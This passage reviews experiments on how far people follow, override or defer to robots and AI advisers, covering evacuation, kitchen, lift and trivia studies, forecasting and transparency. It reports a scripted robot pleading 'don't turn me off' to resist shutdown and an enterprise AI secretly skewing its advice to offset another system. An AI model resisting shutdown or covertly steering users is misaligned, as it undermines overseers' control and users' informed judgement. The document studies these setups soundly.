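The best-known experiment on faulty guidance is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016). A robot led each participant along a hallway to a meeting room. Smoke then filled the hallway, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. According to the summary in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022), every participant followed the robot's direction, including those who had just watched it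 make a navigation error. In later trials, fewer participants followed the robot when it pointed towards a dark room with a couch in the way.

Only about a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had come in through. The others may have deferred in the sense that they never formed their own judgement, but they didn't weigh two exits and choose the robot's.

Salem and colleagues found something similar a year earlier with a robot in a home. The robot made strange requests, such as asking people to pour orange juice on a plant, which 27 of 40 participants did. Participants noticed when the robot malfunctioned, but they cooperated with a faulty robot about as much as with one that worked properly. None of them gave the robot's authority as a reason for cooperating.

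Washburn and colleagues offer two explanations, other than trust, for why people follow a robot regardless of how it performs. One is that people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, and volunteering for an experiment is a small request. In a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser, people who had answered a short telephone survey about household products were twice as likely to agree later to let a survey team into their homes. The other is that people absorbed in a task miss things in plain view. A participant who is busy watching a robot may not see another exit.

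Washburn and colleagues recruited students in a university library to follow a remotely controlled delivery robot and leave a package at each of three stops. On one route, the last stop was in front of an emergency exit. The robot beeped and waited for a minute, and nobody opened the door.

Washburn and colleagues take this as evidence that people did not overtrust the robot, but the participants were unsure what its cue meant. By the standard of Boos and colleagues, leaving the door shut was not an override, because the participants had perceived the cue without understanding it. When the robot nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning. At a different door, people understood what to do only when the robot asked them aloud to open it.

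The robot also stopped outside a common room that looked as if it might be private. Among people on their own, 2 of 11 took an unlabelled package inside, compared with 5 of 7 when the package had a label. Groups of friends always went in. The labelled packages came on a different route about a week later, so the label may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits with the confusion at the emergency exit, since people were reluctant to do something questionable when they had to guess what the robot meant.

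The evidence on attention is more limited because very few people took part in these trials. At one stop, about half of participants noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and none did when the robot was more engaging. The researchers also excluded ten trials in which someone followed the robot and delivered nothing, leaving 26. Some of those ten people may have been refusing, in which case the exclusion removed the behaviour the experiment was studying.

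People refuse robots more often in some other settings. Washburn and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Booth and colleagues had a robot ask students to let it into their dormitory. Most students who were alone turned it away. Groups were more willing, and individuals were as willing as groups when the robot carried a box of cookies. In interviews, many of the students who had let it in said they had recognised the security risk, so warning them about it would probably have achieved little.

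### On video and in the room

Researchers often replace the robot with a video, which is cheap, safe and identical for every participant. But a robot on a screen may be easier to refuse. In 2011, Bainbridge and colleagues compared people who interacted with a robot in the same room and people who saw it over a live video link. Both groups generally went along with simple requests, but when the robot indicated that they should put a stack of books in the bin, people were more likely to do it if the robot was physically present.

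In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, participants acted as remote operators, who normally see the robot on a screen, and they actually chose its next action. The problem is greater when researchers show people a robot and ask what they would do if they met it.

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) used such stated choices to study encounters with an unfamiliar robot. In their three scenarios, a robot tells someone to follow it during a fire alarm, to place a driving licence or other ID on its back, or to unplug the internet cable of another robot that it says has malfunctioned. In one study, 46 people recruited at a university watched videos and then answered an interviewer's questions. The videos showed either a Turtlebot (a small box on wheels) or a TIAGo (larger and partly human in shape). In another study, 50 people considered the same scenarios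 online, first without knowing who had sent the robot and then assuming that a relevant specialist, such as a fire marshal, had sent it.

| Share who said they would comply | Turtlebot video | TIAGo video | Online, sender unknown | Online, sent by a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot in a fire | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over ID | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

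Neither robot was more persuasive in every scenario. Participants said the TIAGo's size and build made it seem competent, which helped it persuade them in the fire scenario. Some found the Turtlebot cute and unthreatening and would have unplugged the cable for it.

Between 66% and 88% of people in the first study said they would unplug the cable, but only 32% said so in the second. The participants came from different places, and those in the first study saw a moving robot and answered to an interviewer, so it is impossible to know what caused the gap. The gap is larger than the difference between the two robots in any scenario, and larger than the effect of naming a specialist. Either figure could be a very poor estimate of how many people would actually unplug the cable.

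Stated choices are more useful for comparing two versions of a request put to similar people in the same way. If naming a specialist raises stated compliance by 12 percentage points, it may well raise actual compliance too, even if the actual rates differ. Stated choices also show what worries people. Those who kept their ID wanted to know what would happen to it, a question a designer can answer.

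### A robot in charge

People might defer more to a robot that seems to have authority over them. *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) tested this with a physical robot arm that handed people ingredients as they followed two recipes at a mock stove. As a "supervisor", the robot announced each step and passed the ingredient unprompted. As a "subordinate", it said it was still learning and waited for the participant to request each item by name. Once in each recipe, it handed over the wrong item, such as a mushroom instead of sausage. The researchers recorded whether participants cut up the wrong ingredient or put it in the pot.

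Participants cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of 35 with the subordinate. In four of the nine cases, the participant hadn't noticed the mistake. They later explained that the courgette had looked like the spinach in the recipe, or that they hadn't been thinking about it much. In the other five, participants pointed out the mistake aloud but used the ingredient anyway, so they clearly gave up their own judgement. These five cases make up 17% of the supervisor trials, compared with 30% for all nine.

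Authority may explain why they gave in, but the roles also differed in who asked for the ingredient. Participants working with the subordinate had just asked for sausage, so a mushroom was obviously wrong, while those working with the supervisor had only heard the robot mention sausage. Asking for the ingredient works like the first answer in a sequential protocol. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's apparent expertise and its more active role may have confounded the result.

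The robot supervisor's instruction was also ambiguous, because the robot named one ingredient and handed over another. A participant who cooked the mushroom disobeyed what the robot said but went along with what it did. The researchers excluded five people who had worked with the supervisor but didn't think it had much authority. These people may have been the most likely to object, so excluding them could have inflated the rate.

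Eight of the nine cases occurred in the first recipe, so 8 of the 15 people working with the supervisor used the wrong ingredient the first time. In the second recipe, the robot admitted its mistake after three seconds, and only one person used the wrong ingredient. Karli and colleagues suggest that admitting a mistake promptly may prevent this kind of deference. It seems likely to help, especially for people who were already hesitating. However, everyone completed the recipes in the same order, so by the second one they had already seen the robot hand over something wrong and replace it, which alone could have made them more careful.

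In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, a robot that tried to persuade people to change their answers in memory and attention tasks was more successful as an equal than as a superior. The superior robot had the power to punish, which seems to have made people resist it. The supervisor in the kitchen had no such power, and people may have deferred to it because it appeared to know the recipe rather than because of its rank.

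### Asking politely

A robot can also put pressure on people by how it words a request. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, showed 335 people online a first-person video of a small lift. Participants imagined they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. A computer-generated delivery robot then arrived, but the lift had room for only one of them. The robot either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or said "Let me go first!", and explained that its food delivery was getting cold. Participants who gave way had to wait 30 seconds before the study continued, so their choice had a small but real consequence.

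Beforehand, the researchers told some participants that the robot would give priority to humans and others that it wouldn't always do so. In one round, the robot made no request, and between 34% and 48% of each group let it go first. The next table gives the figures for the round with a request.

| What participants expected | What the robot did | Gave way to a polite request | Gave way to a command |
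|---|---|---|---|
| It would wait | It waited | 68% | 50% |
| It would go first | It went first | 83% | 65% |
| It would wait | It went first | 62% | 56% |

Babel and colleagues conclude that politeness made the robot more acceptable to people but no more effective at getting them to comply. They base the second conclusion on three separate tests, one for each row, none of which was statistically significant. But the polite request did better in every row, averaging 71% against 57%, and a single test on all the participants would probably have found a significant difference. The safer conclusion is that politeness helped somewhat.

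They put more weight on expectations, because the highest figure, 83%, came from people who had been led to expect an assertive robot. Some of these people may have given up. When the robot was set to go first, it entered the lift whatever the participant chose, and participants had already seen it do this in the round without a request. Letting it go first was then less of a free choice, and Boos and colleagues require a free choice for compliance to count as deliberate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants who expected the robot to wait had also seen it push ahead, and only 62% of them gave way to the polite request.

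People who wanted to go first and saw the robot enter anyway reported about twice as much reactance as those who had been willing to let it go first. In several groups, people said they would be more willing to yield to a human courier who behaved the same way. For example, 86% said they would yield to a courier who asked politely and then waited, compared with 68% for the robot. The comparison is rough because they saw the robot on video but only imagined the courier.

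Babel and colleagues note that a real robot's size, speed and position in front of the doors could also change what people do. Someone may step aside for a large moving machine to stay safe, and a researcher would have trouble telling that apart from courtesy.

### A plea against an instruction

In the experiments so far, nobody told participants to refuse the robot. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) asked 106 students to complete a task with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and then switch it off. As each student was about to do so, the robot contradicted the instruction, saying, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

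Every participant in Őrsi and colleagues' experiment eventually followed the experimenter's instruction to switch the robot off. However, 35 of them first told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't want to do it or didn't know what to do. They switched the robot off after the experimenter assured them that it was safe. Őrsi and colleagues report that these participants, 33% of the total, complied with the robot's request, which is too strong a description. The paper doesn't separate those who refused from those who only wanted advice, so the share who sided with the robot could be well below a third.

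In a 2018 study by Horstmann and colleagues, the experimenter told people that they could switch a robot off if they liked, and about a third left it on when it objected. In a 2007 study by Bartneck and colleagues, everyone switched the robot off, but they hesitated almost three times as long if it had behaved intelligently and agreeably. People can therefore find an override difficult even when all of them carry it out.

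Őrsi and colleagues also varied the relationship between the student and the robot. Some students guided the robot across a board, others took turns with it as equals, and a third group only described a route to it. Among the students in charge, 28% left the robot on, compared with 34% of the equals and 36% of the third group, with no measurable difference between the groups. Students in charge switched the robot off more quickly when they refused its plea, and took longer to decide when they left it on.

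Students who felt more tension after the plea, or more discomfort with the robot, were more likely to leave it on. They might have felt sorry for it, or frozen because they didn't know what was expected of them, but Őrsi and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also report that people with negative attitudes to robots were more likely to switch it off. That result is uncertain because it appears only in a statistical model they chose after trying several, and a simple comparison of the two groups found no difference.

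### Following a robot without trusting it

Researchers often treat compliance with a robot as a sign of trust. Robinette and colleagues asked participants after the evacuation whether their decision to follow the robot showed that they trusted it. Weerawardhana and colleagues object that this question is leading and may have hidden other reasons for following the robot. In their own studies, they asked people why they would or wouldn't comply, without mentioning trust.

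Many people who would follow the robot in a fire thought they had no alternative. One wrote that they had no idea where else to go. Another would rather gamble that the robot belonged to the organisation than risk being caught in the fire. Participants also made up a purpose for the robot. Some assumed that a robot asking for ID must be checking visitors for security, although nobody had told them so. Others judged it by robots they knew from films or advertisements, and one said it reminded them of the clever little robots in *Star Wars*.

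Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that following a robot is evidence of trust only if the person feels both at risk and free to choose, a condition they take from earlier work by Lee and See. The fire involves plenty of risk but little sense of choice, so on this view the evacuation scenario that made robot overtrust famous is a poor way to measure trust. Unplugging a cable is a free choice, but people saw little risk in it. Only the request for ID involves both risk and choice, and most people refused it.

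The objection is persuasive but has limits. Someone who would rather risk following the robot than face the fire is making themselves vulnerable to the robot, and some definitions count that as trust, even if it is reluctant. Several participants also mentioned trust without prompting, for example when describing how smoothly the robot moved. Weerawardhana and colleagues did not use a trust questionnaire, so they can't tell how much the participants who gave other reasons trusted the robot. Participants were also explaining what they would do in an imagined emergency, and their reasons may have little to do with why people act in a real one.

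The kitchen experiment supports the same point with actual behaviour. After the first recipe, participants rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100. The supervisor averaged 63 and the subordinate 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 15 people working with the supervisor, 8 had used the wrong ingredient, while nobody working with the subordinate had. A five-point gap in trust hardly seems enough to explain such a large difference in behaviour, although small samples can hide a real difference in trust.

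Weerawardhana and colleagues tested several remedies, including having the robot add an assurance to its request. A further 50 people rated several kinds of assurance, including statistics, guarantees of success and background information. In the fire and cable scenarios, more people gave the top rating to repeating the instruction than to any other option. Background information did best in the ID scenario. These preferences are weak evidence, since the differences between scenarios were not statistically significant and the average ratings gave different winners for the fire and the cable. They also concern what would make people comply, which is useful only if the robot is right. Later experiments on explanations in evacuation and reconnaissance tasks address that problem more directly.

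### Obeying the experimenter

A participant may also follow a robot because a scientist put it there. In the library study, students had agreed to help test a delivery robot by following it. In the switch-off study, a student who paused when the robot spoke could reasonably have wondered whether the plea was a fault, a test or a new instruction, and asking the experimenter was a sensible response in each case.

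The same explanation applies to the more disturbing results on obedience. Őrsi and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which a robot persuaded people to undress for a fake medical examination, and a 2018 one in which most participants hesitated but then obeyed unethical instructions from a robot that resembled a famous person. Karli and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people continued tedious work because a robot told them to. In obedience experiments where a person gives the orders, people follow destructive orders from someone in authority. When a robot gives the orders, the authority could be either the robot or the researcher responsible for it, and participants may assume that the researcher would step in before anything serious happened.

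One way to separate the two is to compare robots that have different standing with the participant but the same researcher behind them. In the kitchen experiment, the supervisor robot and the subordinate robot got very different results, so a general wish to please the researchers can't explain all of the behaviour, though it could explain part of it. A participant who has noticed the wrong ingredient might still use it because they think the researchers want them to follow the robot's instructions.

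Staged emergencies are also hard to interpret because participants know that a university is unlikely to put them in real danger. Someone who suspects that the smoke is staged risks nothing by following the robot, and may follow it because the experiment is obviously about the robot. This would make people look more deferential than they are. A real emergency could also increase deference, because fear and haste leave people less able to look for another exit. Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest that such pressure can remove a person's sense of having a choice. It is therefore hard to know whether a staged fire overstates or understates how many people would follow a robot in a real one.

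Asking participants afterwards whether they believed in the emergency helps only a little, because someone who followed a faulty robot has a reason to claim they knew it was safe, and someone who was fooled may not want to admit it. Researchers can more easily create real stakes when those stakes are small. The wait at the lift took 30 seconds of participants' time, and the students at the dormitory door were deciding about the security of the building where they lived. These situations are less dramatic than a fire, but they gave participants less reason to treat the consequences as pretend.

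## Experiments with on-screen AI advice

An on-screen experiment can collect dozens of decisions from each person, while many robot experiments collect only one. In the diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants each judged 120 patients, which produced more than 5,000 pairs of answers. The researchers knew which disease every patient had, and they chose the cases so that exactly half of the advice was wrong. Researchers can use data like these to calculate how often people adopt right advice and resist wrong advice.

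The drawback is that the answers have few consequences. The patients are invented, so a misdiagnosis harms nobody, and these participants expected a bonus of at most 50 pence for accuracy. The rates from screen experiments also may not carry over to robots, because people can find it harder to refuse a robot that is in the room with them.

### Letting an AI answer unseen

In most of these experiments, people see a recommendation and then decide how to use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether people would let an AI system act before seeing its answer. The researchers ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players knew the AIs only by nicknames and had to judge them by their performance.

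In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question that started with hard clues and moved on to easier ones. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and barred it from the rest of the question. To prevent this, teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. One team immediately muted an AI that answered "Willy Wonka" instead of "Christ" after a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat.

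A team that leaves an AI unmuted defers to it, because the team gives up its own judgement on any question the AI answers first. Muting an AI does not necessarily show general distrust of it. Teams still saw a muted AI's suggestions in the other part of the game, so they could mute an AI that interrupted too readily and still use its advice there.

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The researchers also compared each muting with the best possible moment, which they calculated using all the questions and the AI's answers. By that standard, 73% of mutings came too late, 18% too early and 9% at the right time. However, a team that has never seen an AI fail has little reason to mute it, so some of the lateness was unavoidable. The estimates are also uncertain because nobody knows whether a human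 would have answered correctly if the AI had not answered.

### Missing help and being misled

The other part of the game used a sequential protocol, with advice from both of the team's AIs, and produced 1,440 decisions. The teams missed help in 3.9% of the cases where they could have used it, and the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they started with the right answer. The next table breaks down these rates. Its last column is calculated from the published rates.

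| | Decisions | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed help: first answer wrong, team did not adopt the right one** | 998 | 3.9% | 39 |
| Team was confident | 178 | 16.9% | 30 |
| Team was unsure | 820 | 1.1% | 9 |
| One AI repeated the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% | 20 |
| Neither AI repeated it | 967 | 2.0% | 19 |
| **Misled: first answer right, team switched to a wrong one** | 666 | 1.7% | 11 |
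| At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 12.9% | 8 |

The low rate of missed help mostly reflects questions the teams couldn't answer. They were unsure of their first answer in 820 of the 998 cases and had little reason to defend it. When they were confident and wrong, they missed help about 17% of the time. The teams also earned no points for first answers, so they may have given up on hard questions early, knowing the AIs' answers were coming.

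Even so, these teams were far better at telling good advice from bad than the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review study, who switched to right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate. Expertise and the type of question probably both helped. A trivia player may recognise an answer they couldn't recall, but being told that a hotel review is fake doesn't make it look much different.

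The denominators add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study. Gor and colleagues also report that 42.8% of first answers were right, which would be about 616 rather than 666. They describe the 1.7% as a share of all cases where the team started out right, but their formula covers only those where at least one AI was wrong. The 666 cases fit the broader description better. In 421 of them the two AIs gave the same answer, usually the team's own right answer, so there was no wrong advice to mislead the team.

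A fairer comparison uses only the decisions where the two AIs disagreed with each other. Teams missed help in 6.2% of 581 such cases and were misled in 4.5% of 245. Missed help is still more common, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than in the headline figures.

### When a second AI agrees

Agreement between the AIs had a large effect on switching. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched 45% of the time, even if one was right. Gor and colleagues give no denominators for these three rates, which can't cover the same decisions as the missed-help figures. In those figures, teams with disagreeing AIs failed to take the right answer only 6.2% of the time.

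Teams missed the most help when one AI repeated their wrong answer. This happened in only 31 cases where help was available, but those cases account for about half of all the missed help. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It could also be a sensible rule that sometimes fails. At least one AI agreed with a correct first answer 604 times, so teams had good reason to take agreement as a good sign.

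They also write that teams were misled more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. But their own breakdown shows no misled teams among the 421 cases where the AIs agreed. Most of the misled teams had seen both AIs disagree with their answer and with each other, and being outnumbered seems to have shaken their confidence.

### How far people move towards a number

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which people could move part of the way towards the advice, rather than only keep or switch their answer as the trivia teams did. As part of a university course assignment, 69 people played a city manager who had to forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. A quarter of their score depended on the first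 forecast, which gave them a reason to take it seriously.

The advice carried one of three labels: "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or "human expert". The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, without using an AI or an expert. They measured reliance both as the average weight of advice and as a fitted weight, the single value that best predicts everyone's final forecasts.

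| Label on the advice | Fitted weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People relied most on the enterprise AI according to the fitted weights, but least according to the average weight of advice. Both measures use almost the same data, but the fitted weight gives much more influence to rounds where the first forecast was far from the advice.

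Suppose one forecaster says 100, sees advice of 110 and stays at 100, while another says 100, sees advice of 200 and moves to 180. Their weights of advice are 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. The fitted weight minimises squared errors, so each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the initial forecast and the advice. The second forecaster's gap is ten times as large, so it counts a hundred times as much, and the fitted weight is 0.79.

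The higher fitted weights therefore suggest that participants moved proportionally further towards the advice when their first forecasts were far from it, perhaps because they realised they had misjudged the task. The average weight of advice better describes a typical decision, while the fitted weight is more useful for predicting large revisions. Neither reliably ranks the labels, because the differences between the average weights could easily be due to chance and each label appeared with different tasks in a fixed order.

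When participants saw both AIs' numbers, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast. Liu and Sinchaisri also tested whether the enterprise AI could take advantage of this blending by offsetting the personal AI's error. If the true answer was 500 and the personal AI said 540, the enterprise AI would say 460, so that the average of the two would be correct. Participants did not know about the adjustment. Their final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise advice was unadjusted, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

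One reason the errors didn't cancel is that people kept part of their own first forecast. Reliance is also hard to score when there are several advisers, because someone who rejected the enterprise AI's wrong number in favour of the personal AI's would have made a corrective override but ended up just as wrong.

### Getting hold of the advice

People can only follow or override advice they have seen. In ten rounds of the forecasting game, participants saw the personal AI's number only if they typed a code before a timer ran out. With a four-character code and ten seconds, they obtained the advice in 50.7% of 138 rounds. With a ten-character code, they obtained it in 29.7% of rounds when they had ten seconds and 19.6% when they had eight.

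Participants tried to get the advice in 42% of the eight-second rounds, but more than half of those attempts failed, so a log of only the advice they opened would make it look as if most of them had lost interest. Because the harder codes came later in the game, boredom or growing confidence may explain some of the decline. Individual habits also varied widely. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in these ten rounds, and three obtained it every time.

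### The mix of cases

Two equally accurate AI systems can produce very different reliance scores. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, which they were told was very rare in Europe. One AI model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often.

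On a full set of test cases, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the dengue-heavy model 73%. The researchers then selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each, so that participants saw two models with the same accuracy.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 0.87 |

With the dengue-heavy model, participants kept more of their right answers but accepted very little correct advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it. This does not seem to have made them more discerning, since their sum was lower than the value of about 1 that random switching would give. They gave up right answers in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, and adopted right advice in only 12% of the cases where they needed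 it.

The cases may explain part of this. Much of the dengue-heavy model's correct advice was probably "dengue", which participants had good reason to doubt because they had read that it was very rare. Dengue was common only in the sample the researchers had put together. Participants who sensibly applied what they had read would have scored badly on relative AI reliance.

Choosing cases so that half the advice is wrong creates a similar problem. It gives researchers enough errors to study, but it also makes the AI much less useful than it would normally be. Participants who start to doubt the AI are right to do so in the experiment, but the same doubt would be misplaced at the model's usual accuracy of 82%. The ratios measured on these cases may therefore not predict how people would treat the same AI in ordinary use.

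### Payment and feedback

In 2026, Shaw and Nave tested whether people check advice more carefully when mistakes have consequences for them, using reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Those who consulted it usually adopted its wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it did worse than people without one.

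Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. It corresponds to the kind of deference in which a person never forms a judgement. Participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid for each right answer and told immediately whether they were right, but many still accepted wrong ones. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

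Feedback is more likely than payment to improve discrimination, since it shows people when the AI fails. Payment can only make people try harder, which won't help someone who has no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Outside the laboratory, feedback may arrive late or never. For example, a person who takes a chatbot's advice about a career or a friendship doesn't learn what would have happened otherwise.

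### Repeated use

When the trivia teams' two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which the teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Gor and colleagues take this as evidence that teams learned which AI to believe. The teams may well have learned this, since they saw the results of earlier questions. But the later rounds were knockout matches, which only the more successful teams reached, and each round had its own theme, so some of the improvement could have come from stronger teams or easier choices.

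People can also pick up an AI's mistakes through repeated exposure. As participants worked through cases with the dengue-heavy model, they diagnosed dengue more often even before they saw its advice. With the balanced model, they diagnosed it less often over time. Von Felten and colleagues did not give participants the correct diagnoses as they went along, so people seem to have picked up each model's tendencies without knowing whether they were sound.

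Both experiments lasted hours at most. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. After each session, participants reported how willing they were to take the chatbot's advice.

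On the first day, both personalised groups reported less uptake of the advice than the group with the ordinary chatbot. Uptake then rose in all three groups, fastest in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues write that the questionnaire group caught up, but their estimates imply that it had closed about half of the gap, or slightly more, by the fifth day. The group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations did not measurably catch up.

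Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the low initial uptake might be reactance, because a chatbot that seems to know someone from the start can feel intrusive. This doesn't explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day but was still received less well. As they acknowledge, both personalised chatbots had the same instructions about tailoring their replies, which the ordinary one lacked. Their wording may have made the advice less appealing, whatever the chatbot knew.

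The daily measure was reported uptake of the chatbot's advice. The researchers did not observe whether anyone followed it, for example by having a difficult conversation it had recommended. The study also had no standard for judging whether the advice was right, so a rise in uptake could be an improvement or growing overreliance.

After the last session, participants did a task that came closer to measuring behaviour. They listed unusual uses for a household object with the help of an AI's suggestions, and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible, and the personalised groups accepted no more of these than the control group did. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and may not replicate. This evidence suggests that five days of personalised conversation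 did not make people noticeably less critical.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It usually did better than people alone, but in many cases people would have done even better by copying the AI. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the people, and to fall short when it was the AI. Results were also worse for decision tasks, such as classifying images or making forecasts, than for tasks that involved creating something.

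The birdwatcher's results follow the same pattern. A person who is worse than the AI at a task is often also worse at recognising the AI's mistakes. The average is less informative about any single system, because the experiments covered many tasks and AI models, most of them much weaker than current ones. A stronger AI would make fewer errors, but they might not be easier to spot.

The trivia teams are an exception. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's were right 59.4% of the time, but their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick would have scored 77.6%. The question writers combined clues that are hard for people with clues that are hard for AI, so that each side could fill gaps in the other's knowledge.

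The AI advice may not account for all of the improvement. Every team had a second chance to discuss each question, and only the second answer earned points. Gor and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so they could not measure how much the teams would have improved on their own.

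## Experiments on transparency: which information helps people override wrong advice

A wrong recommendation often looks like a right one, so designers add information to help people tell them apart. A robot might, for example, describe what its sensors detected or state how confident it is. This information improves people's judgement if they override more of the wrong advice or accept more of the right advice, without doing worse at the other. Many experiments instead measure how much people trust the system or how often they follow it, and an explanation can increase both without helping anyone catch an error.

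### Kinds of information

"Interpretive transparency" has no settled definition, and researchers disagree about whether transparency belongs to the machine or to the person using it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, defines it as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes it as the operator's awareness of such things. An interface can display a great deal that its operator doesn't understand, so a system can be transparent under one definition but not the other.

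Under the working definition, transparency means that a user can work out what a recommendation is based on and how far to trust it. This covers at least five kinds of information, which the medicine robot can illustrate.

| What the user learns | Example | Closest level in Chen and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| What the system sensed | The camera read "4 pm" on the label | 1 |
| Why it recommends this | The tablet is due eight hours after the morning dose | 2 |
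| How sure it is | The robot is 70% sure of the time | 3 |
| Where its data came from | Someone edited the schedule on Tuesday | None |
| What would make it wrong | The camera misreads labels in poor light | 2 or 3 |

The model's three levels follow Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and predict what will happen next. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen, including the chance of failure and any uncertainty about the prediction. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

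The model matches the five kinds only loosely. It has no separate category for the origin of data, which matters in a home where several people can edit a schedule. It also attaches uncertainty to predictions, but a user may need to know how sure the robot is about something in the present, such as the text on a label.

Chen and colleagues point out that transparency should lower people's trust in an unreliable system. They also list an outcome missing from the four-way table of correct and incorrect adherence and override, in which someone rejects a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another wrong action. For example, a user might rightly doubt that a tablet is due at four, but take it at six when it was due at five. Knowing that a recommendation is wrong may therefore be of little use to someone who can't work out what to do instead.

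### A robot scout with a faulty camera

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compared several kinds of information in an online simulation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model for choosing actions when sensors give imperfect information about the world. The robot's model stored its sensor readings, beliefs and expected results separately, so software could turn each into a sentence.

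On three missions, each participant searched eight buildings in a town with a robot. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died and had to search the whole town again. One version of the robot was always right. Another had a camera that couldn't detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe.

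Some participants received only the robot's verdict. Others also received readings from its chemical sensor and camera, from those two sensors plus a microphone, or a confidence level such as 78%. The next table shows the results for the faulty robot, with estimates in the last two columns.

| Added information | Correct decisions | Decisions that followed the robot | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden |
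|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 74.2% | 43% | 22% |
| Two sensors | 74.0% | 77.0% | 41% | 19% |
| Three sensors | 87.0% | 81.5% | 66% | 9% |
| Confidence level | 91.9% | 84.6% | 72% | 4% |

The estimates come from comparing the two published percentages. When the robot is right, following it is also the correct decision, so the percentages can differ only because of what people do when it is wrong:

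correct decisions − decisions that followed = error rate × (2 × share of wrong advice overridden − 1)

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill from the same year, puts the robot's error rate at 16.7%. When the robot gave a confidence level, the difference was 91.9 − 84.6 = 7.3 points, which implies that people overrode about 72% of the wrong advice. These figures are rough because participants who died in the simulation searched some buildings again and may have remembered where the danger was.

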